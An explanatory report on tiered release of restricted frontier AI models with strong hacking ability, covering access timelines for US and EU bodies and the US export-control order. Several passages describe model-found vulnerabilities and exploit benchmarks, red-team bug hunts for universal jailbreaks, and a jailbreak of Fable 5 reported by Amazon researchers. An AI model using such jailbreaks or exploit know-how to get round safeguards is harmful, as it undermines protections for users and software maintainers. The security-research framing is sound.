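# Access to restricted frontier AI models in the United States and Europe, and whether tiered release can be fair or effective

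## Why are some AI models withheld from the public, and what is tiered release?

In a tiered release, a developer gives different groups of users different levels of an AI model's capability, or different safeguards, depending on how far it has vetted them. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a user can get from a model. The practice drew wide attention in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and attack software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to a chosen group of companies and software maintainers so that they could repair their systems first.

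That made Mythos Preview a restricted model, meaning one that its developer gives only to approved users because of the harm others could do with it. Users apply for approval through a trusted-access programme, which vets and monitors them. Restricted models are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, not purpose-built hacking tools. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's account of its own tests, that the company did not explicitly train the model to attack software. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A company that makes a model better at programming therefore also makes it better at hacking, and has to decide what to do with it.

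### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a method that uses that flaw. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, and it protects only machines where it has been installed.

Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver acknowledges which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of an acknowledged range made sense but didn't check the start. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attacker could send a start value roughly two billion away from the real one, which would overflow the system's arithmetic, make it write to an invalid memory address, and crash the machine remotely. The maintainers have since patched the bug.

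Many vulnerabilities never become useful exploits. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that many services rely on, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it, so their work is the same up to that point. OpenAI, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), gave the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" and who could be preparing either a patch or a break-in. Defenders also want to write exploits, though this looks more plainly offensive, because a working exploit proves that a reported bug is real. Patches, in turn, can help attackers. In ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd,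 the model receives an unpatched copy of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, together with the patch for one flaw, and has to build an attack from them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 21 of 41 cases, while no other model did so in any case on the same set-up. Once a fix is published, users therefore need to install it before attackers can use it to work out an attack.

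### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's own developers. Some were in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, make guesses, run the program and write a report. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an attack in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning. This matters for misuse because scarce expertise had been one of the things holding attackers back.

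The most quoted result comes from a test of turning known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. That number somewhat overstates the model's ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the test ran without the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage a malicious page can do, and almost every successful run used the same two bugs. With those bugs removed, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

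Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, and outsiders could not check most of them at the time because Anthropic was withholding details of unfixed flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports independent tests. The main one was a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had initial access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

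Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, assesses Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits separately from its ability to find flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. The evidence that it is unusually good at finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, and older models with that budget might have found many of the same bugs. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, received one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model.

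The jump in exploit-building is well supported, although the jump in discovery is uncertain. This uncertainty does not undermine the decision to restrict the model, because Anthropic was most worried about exploit-building. Cheng and colleagues name it as a primary reason for the careful rollout.

### Why Anthropic held it back

The argument was mostly about timing. At launch, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, and anyone else with the same model could have searched for the rest. Carlini and colleagues expect such tools to favour defenders eventually, as fuzzers did. Attackers also used fuzzers, which feed software random input until it breaks, but these programs are now a standard part of securing open-source code. The researchers warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short run if developers release such models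 carelessly. Restriction was meant to create lead time, the period in which approved defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have.

Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class, though not necessarily this one, to everyone, once it had safeguards that could catch the most dangerous outputs. No rule required the restriction, which was the company's own judgement. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not follow from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published set of safety commitments.

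### Forms of release

A developer with such a model has roughly four options:

- General release with safeguards, where anyone can use the model and filters block or divert dangerous requests.
- Vetted access with fewer safeguards, where users apply and show who they are and what work they do.
- Invitation only, where the developer picks the users.
- No release, where the model stays inside the company.

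Mythos Preview went through two of these stages within weeks. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, and the first invited partners were using the model several weeks before the April announcement. In February, OpenAI also began a programme that combined identity-based access for security work with an invitation-only level for researchers who needed more permissive models.

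Since June 2026, the clearest example of general and vetted release side by side has been Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic launched both on 9 June, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved users, and they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect traffic for signs of misuse. When one flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 went to the security partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic's early data showed no such handover in more than 95% of Fable sessions, and in those sessions the two models performed effectively the same.

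The tiers cannot all be ranked from least to most access, because different tiers can lift different safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme that would give biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards off and its cybersecurity safeguards still on. A hospital's security team and a gene-therapy laboratory can therefore each have access that the other lacks.

The current versions keep this arrangement. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Mythos 5.2* pages, Anthropic offers Fable to ordinary subscribers, with many flagged requests going to weaker models, and limits Mythos to vetted organisations. Both models have the same listed price, but approval gives an organisation access without certain filters.

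In April, withholding the model meant that the public could not use it at all. Now the public uses it every day and a filter blocks the restricted uses, so a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block) can give someone a higher tier of access without approval. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a paid bug hunt without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests, though the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks total prevention is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can catch them. The filter also affects honest users. At launch, Fable 5 handed over most questions on biology and chemistry, whether or not they were dangerous.

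Even general release with safeguards is now partly on hold. Eadicicco reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Lotz reported the same day that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

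### From GPT-2 to "defenders first"

OpenAI was already withholding models in 2019, when it trained its text generator GPT-2 in several sizes and at first shared only the smaller ones, fearing that the larger ones would write convincing fake news. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) criticizes this approach as crude, because the smaller models were worse at everything, not only at fake news, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it freely. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, thought that, in general, when developers share only part of their software, users either know too little to run it or know enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the last piece of code that produces text, for fear of offensive output. Users could either get no text from it or find a substitute for the missing code online and run the complete chatbot.

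Shevlane proposed instead that developers keep the model on their own servers and let people use it remotely. This approach, called structured access, needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. The developer can then monitor how people use the model, cut off those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the model. OpenAI was already running GPT-3 in roughly this way, and Shevlane mentioned that the approach also allowed tiered access for different kinds of user.

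Later proposals added an order of priority, called "differential access", in which defenders get a dangerous capability before others do. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies the term to Anthropic's April programme. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 to be initially withheld from the public entirely. He notes that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 as a precaution because it did not know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic already had working exploits.

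### The public bodies involved

Five public bodies come up repeatedly in the dispute over access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, often before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, the rules on giving sensitive technology to foreigners. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, helps member states and EU institutions defend their networks.

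### Two tests: effective and fair

A tiered release is effective if it slows misuse, or gives defenders useful time, compared with what would have happened without it. That comparison is hard to make. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months, which would limit how much time any one company could gain by withholding its model. Some of Epoch AI's evidence also suggests that attackers could already find many of the same flaws with older or freely downloadable models. If so, part of the capability being restricted was already available to them.

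A tiered release programme is fair if the people it leaves out could accept the reasons for the order of access. Those reasons must concern the applicant's need and the risk of misuse, and apply equally to similar cases, and someone must be accountable for the decision. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper on the gap between industry and academic laboratories, raises this concern for researchers, asking how such schemes can avoid entrenching existing inequalities. Shevlane addressed the related charge that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, replying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead. On this view, giving everyone the technology lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others do.

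A tiered release programme can be fair or effective without being both. If it served only the largest American software firms, it might protect billions of devices, but its operators might be unable to justify the wait to a European hospital. An open lottery among qualified defenders would treat applicants alike, but could waste most of the lead time on organisations with no staff to write patches.

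## Who got access, and when?

American companies were already using Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. OpenAI gave dozens of European companies access to its own security model in May, and Anthropic reportedly admitted organisations from seven EU countries in June. ENISA was the first EU institution known to have used one of Anthropic's restricted models, and the European Commission confirmed this only on 10 September. EU institutions therefore waited five months for access to an Anthropic model, but some European companies, including Deutsche Telekom, got a restricted model sooner.

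News reports use "access" for at least three stages. The developer may have offered the model, the developer and recipient may have reached an agreement, or the recipient's staff may be running the model. Months can pass between these stages, and much of the confusion about ENISA comes from mixing them up. The table below separates them as far as possible. In the table, OpenAI's "Cyber" models are versions of its general models that refuse fewer security requests, and GPT-6 Astra is the general model it released in September.

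| Model (2026) | United States | United Kingdom | EU institutions | Companies in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | In use: 11 named partners, the NSA and others | In use: UK AISI. Admitted in June: unnamed organisations | Agreement: ENISA, about 1 June | Admitted in June: unnamed organisations in seven countries |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April) | In use: vetted companies. Briefed: federal agencies | Briefings for government | None reported | None reported |
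| GPT-5.5-Cyber (May) | Preview for vetted infrastructure defenders | Access granted: Sophos | Offer: Commission and AI Office | Access granted: Deutsche Telekom, BBVA, Telefónica, Scalable Capital and others |
| Mythos 5 (June) | In use from 9 June; over 100 organisations regained it after a shutdown | UK AISI briefly tested the public version | In use: ENISA, by 10 September | Existing partners eligible from 9 June; none reported after the shutdown |
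| Mythos 5.1 (September) | A limited set of organisations | UK AISI reportedly without it | ENISA without it | None at launch; applications from October |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | General release | General release | In use: ENISA, within about a week | General release |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | By application | By application | None reported | By application |

Although no European partners have been reported, Anthropic has not publicly named most of its partners, and some could be European organisations that prefer not to disclose their access.

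### February to April: American firms and a few governments

OpenAI opened the first of these schemes, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed on 7 April. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all with headquarters in the United States: the largest cloud providers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software, and gave open-source maintainers a separate way to apply.

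Google could use Mythos Preview on its own software, and other participants could run the model through cloud services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that at least two US federal bodies also had access to Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and defends government networks, was testing the model even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards.

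The UK AISI, which ran the simulated network break-in described above, is the clearest early case of access outside the United States. The institute can test a model and tell the British government what it can do, but testing does not repair a British hospital's software, so Britain's head start over the EU in April was mainly in knowledge.

OpenAI responded to Mythos Preview with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it released through its existing programme the same month. According to Axios, OpenAI showed the model to about 50 federal security staff at an event in Washington and was working with state governments to give them access too. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. That week the company also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, so that they could apply.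 None of these countries is in the EU. Officials who were briefed still had to pass vetting and sign up before they could use the model.

### May: OpenAI's offer to Europe

On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Access to it brought a smaller gain in raw capability than access to Mythos Preview. The public had already had the ordinary GPT-5.5 for two weeks, and OpenAI explains in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. Approved users gained permission to do things like attack a live system they were authorised to test.

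Four days later, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's "OpenAI for Countries" initiative, wrote to the European Commission about the OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan. The plan is a company programme, not an EU policy. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office.

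The EU institutions had only been offered access. *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that OpenAI "plans to offer" GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber to the AI Office, and Cyber Daily's *OpenAI offers EU early access to its cyber security model* (2026) reports that the Commission welcomed the offer. Neither report says that anyone in the Commission had started using the model. According to Quartz, the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said at the time that the Commission was also in contact with Anthropic but that those talks were "not yet at the same stage".

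The companies were further along. On 12 May OpenAI said it was granting Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and dozens more European companies access to its latest models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. Sandle's *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience* also lists Spain's Telefónica, the German financial firm Scalable Capital and the British security company Sophos. All of this comes from OpenAI, and "granting" does not establish when each firm began using the models. Still, OpenAI named the recipients publicly, and any of them could have contradicted it. This is better evidence than exists for any EU company's access to Mythos.

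In June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, this time making it more capable as well as more permissive. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports two other changes that mattered for Europe. OpenAI said it had established partnerships with France, Germany, Poland and EU institutions, among others, and it began letting approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products. Approved organisations had previously used the models mostly on systems they owned or had permission to test, but now a company that had never applied could benefit through an approved security supplier.

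### June: Glasswing grows, then loses its foreign users

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members come from more than 15 countries and add industries that the first group mostly lacked, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations and governments depend on. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

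Anthropic did not name the organisations. Their countries were reported by the Financial Times, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the list: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Seven of these are EU members. The same report names only a few companies, the American firm Okta and South Korea's Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Companies in the EU therefore probably entered Glasswing in June, but it isn't known which.

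It is also unclear how soon they could use the model. Anthropic announced that every new member would have to meet its security requirements before getting access, so a water company admitted on 2 June might have waited anywhere from a few days to several months for Mythos Preview.

US government restrictions then affected many of them. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and let everyone who had Mythos Preview upgrade. Later that month a US export-control directive, an order restricting access by foreign persons, led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers. On 26 June it began restoring Mythos 5, but only to American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June and Fable 5 returned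 to the public the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

A European partner could therefore have used Mythos 5 for less than three weeks in June before losing it. It may have kept the older Mythos Preview, since reports of the order mention only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Either way, the figure of about 200 Glasswing members overstates how many organisations had Anthropic's best security model that summer.

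Anthropic opened another route on 21 August, when customers on its Enterprise plan became able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. The customer chooses the code and gets back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. This is results-only access, in which the user receives a finding or patch from a restricted model but cannot prompt or otherwise direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower because a malicious user cannot steer the model towards an attack.

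The August announcement mentions no nationality condition for these scans. If there was none, a French insurer on the Enterprise plan could have used Mythos 5 to check its code weeks before ENISA had the model. The insurer could not have used the model for penetration testing, in which defenders simulate an attack on their own systems, or on someone else's software.

### Did ENISA have Mythos before September?

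Two accounts from early June disagree on whether ENISA already had access. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, citing unnamed people, that Anthropic "is set to give" ENISA access by letting it join Glasswing, and that the company had told the Commission over the weekend. The Financial Times, as Durán relays it, then reported that ENISA and NATO "have been granted access". Read literally, this means an EU body was in the programme three months before the Commission confirmed anything.

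The Bloomberg version fits better with what came later. Techzine, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes months of argument over the nature and scope of ENISA's access after Anthropic proposed it in late May. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* calls the June step an agreement in principle. The two June reports may not conflict much. Anthropic was admitting organisations before they had met its security requirements, so a well-informed person could truthfully have said that ENISA had been granted access before anyone there could use the model.

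ENISA most likely had an agreement from about 1 June but working access only shortly before 10 September. On that date Regnier became the first named official to confirm actual use, saying that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it", as quoted in AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). His statement covered only Mythos 5, and the Financial Times report came a week before that model existed, so ENISA could have tried Mythos Preview in June without contradicting him. But no report describes it doing so, and both AFP and The Next Web describe September as the end of a long negotiation.

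NATO's access is even less certain. Durán and Techzine both list it as a member of the programme, but neither describes NATO using the model.

### September: what ENISA received

ENISA waited three or five months for access, depending on the starting date. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from June, when selected partners received Mythos 5, while The Next Web counts from the April announcement. Five months better reflects how long ENISA went without a model of this class, because Mythos 5 was only somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview at most tasks. The three-month count is more useful for judging how long it took to turn an agreement into access.

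By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, it was no longer Anthropic's most powerful model, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use the new version. The technology site tbreak (2026) adds that Anthropic was working with the US government to bring in more American and foreign partners. The Commission's spokesman told Techzine that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, and an insider told the same publication that the UK AISI did not have it either. If that is right, the divide in September was between the United States and all other countries, rather than between the English-speaking allies and the EU, as it had been in April.

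ENISA's access is also limited to defensive use, according to Techzine. The Next Web points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of the model ENISA is testing. The same model can give very different results on a security test depending on its filters, so if ENISA found that Mythos 5 refuses to write exploits, that might reflect the filters rather than the underlying model.

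EU companies that joined Glasswing in June may still have been waiting for Mythos 5 to return when ENISA, an EU agency, was already testing it. Techzine reports that the model went only to approved American organisations after 30 June, and ENISA is the only European recipient publicly identified since.

OpenAI gave ENISA access sooner than Anthropic did. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that the agency had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later model in OpenAI's security line, and then GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web emphasizes the contrast, since ENISA had Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

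That comparison is too favorable to OpenAI. Astra was a general release, while Anthropic has never offered Mythos 5 to the public, so the two companies were not being asked for the same thing. Using GPT-5.6-Cyber would be fairer, but the reports do not include the date ENISA got it or the outcome of the May offer to the AI Office. Still, OpenAI gave an EU institution a security model before Anthropic did.

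### October to December: applications open

Until October, Anthropic usually chose which organisations got a Mythos model. On 6 October it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. The program covers Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic also sells Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to the public with more filters. Existing Glasswing members were to move into a level called Specialized Access.

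This let European companies request access to Mythos 5.1, but it is not evidence that any of them received it. Anthropic has not published who applied, who was accepted or where they are based.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November on similar terms. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. The new model is also much cheaper than Mythos Preview, its April predecessor. Once the free credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text) for input to Mythos Preview and $125 per million for output. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 and $40. For a small organisation that has passed the vetting, cost is now less of an obstacle than it was in the spring.

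Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have announced that ENISA has received Mythos 5.1 or 5.2. If ENISA is still using Mythos 5, it is two versions behind, and the gap between the newest two is large. On Anthropic's own test of cyberattack scenarios, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. On a test of rediscovering known flaws without being told where they are, the scores were 78.3% and 89.6%.

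Version numbers are an imperfect guide to capability, though. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on both tests, scoring 67.6% and 81.3%. Approved users can get Opus 5.5 with fewer filters than the public version has. An agency that never received Mythos 5.1 could therefore have made up much of the difference by getting cleared for Opus 5.5, so lacking Mythos 5.2 would matter more.

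The pause on general release that Eadicicco reported on 30 November is separate from the training delay that Lotz reported the same day. It applies to new models, not to those already on sale, such as Fable 5.2. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why the company is slowing down and outlines principles for legislation. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks developers need to go slowly enough to develop AI safely.

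A lasting pause on releases could affect organisations outside the trusted-access programmes more than any single approval or refusal. Since June, organisations that Anthropic turned down have still been able to use Fable for ordinary programming, including much routine security work. If Anthropic gives its next model to vetted organisations but does not release it generally, the others will have no version of it, as happened with Mythos Preview in April.

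## How far does the US government decide who gets access?

AI companies choose most of the users of their restricted models, but the US government can overrule them. In June 2026 it barred Anthropic from giving two models to any foreign person, and two weeks later it approved, by name, the American organisations that could have one of them back. The United States has no general licensing system for AI models. At other times, the government has relied on requests, private talks and the possibility of another order.

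### The objection to more Mythos users

In late April about 50 organisations were using Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wanted to give it to roughly 70 more. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 30 April) reported that members of the Trump administration had told the company they disagreed. The report relied on one unnamed official, though the Wall Street Journal had already published a similar account.

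Officials spoke of security only in general terms. Their more specific worry was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the newcomers without slowing down the government's own use of the model, so the government was objecting partly as a customer. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The company had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

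An Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking to the government about "bringing additional parties in".

The objection's effect is unclear. Nobody has identified a legal power that officials could have used in April to stop the expansion. The objection may have delayed the expansion or changed which organisations were included, but a month later Anthropic added about 150, more than twice as many as in the disputed plan.

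Anthropic had reasons to listen, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court over the "supply chain risk" label while trying to win back government work. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives the agency negotiating the contract a great deal of power. A company in Anthropic's position may follow a request it could legally refuse.

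### The order of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show a new model to the government up to 30 days before release and decide with officials which "trusted partners" should get it early. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power instead.

On Friday 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. The rules define foreign persons as people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and companies incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered a bank in Frankfurt, a German student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

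Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a person is, but not their nationality. The only way to be sure that no foreigner was using the models was to switch them off for everyone, so Anthropic did that the same evening and left its other models on.

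The shutdown also affected parts of the US government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed people, that some NSA analysts learned that Friday they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

Business customers had a further problem because many had built Anthropic's models into tools that send requests automatically, so a foreign employee could be using Fable 5 without knowing it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every such connection and be ready to block or reroute it. The firm called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

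### How access inside the United States can be an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" goods and knowledge (those with both civilian and military uses). Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an American firm that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in Texas is treated as having exported them to India.

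BIS normally controls a technology by publishing a rule. It can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which says that certain exports now need a licence. The bureau has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that NVIDIA received some as recently as last year. BIS can issue them quickly because it doesn't have to invite public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letters also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He confirmed that no such review took place for the Anthropic letter, S&P Global (2026) reported.

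This letter covered every foreign national in the world, which was an unusual use of a familiar instrument. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters usually concern particular buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal authorities Lutnick cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how that risk justifies requiring a licence for a Dutch water company, and Mayer Brown found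 no precedent for using these authorities against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

Using a model over the internet may also not count as an export. The user sends a request and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a "release" of technology, since BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access does not count as one. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau also told companies that remote use of cloud software falls outside the rules. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

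One of the government's two possible replies is that access to a model's answers can, over time, give away some of the technology. In a practice called distillation, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reconstructing an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That is sometimes possible, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the running version.

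The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested the other reply. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer that helps build such a tool might be controlled technology, and the user has plainly received it. But this would justify controlling only some answers, not the whole models named in Lutnick's letter.

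*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority for the order plausible, while Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. These views are closer than they sound, because the legal basis is strong for the few foreign employees who can handle the weights but weak for the millions of people who only type questions. A court might still have upheld the order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that judges give the government leeway on national security, and that the "supply chain risk" label was still in force months after commentators had predicted its quick defeat.

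One Fable 5 customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued in federal court on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it had asked for, so whether remote access is an export probably remains an open question.

### Did the jailbreak justify the order?

The government acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the problem. Rozenshtein reports the government's side as told by Sacks, who had left the White House by then. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. He also said the jailbreak made possible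 the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. It said the letter contained no details of the concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that no developer could release anything if the government recalled models over findings this narrow.

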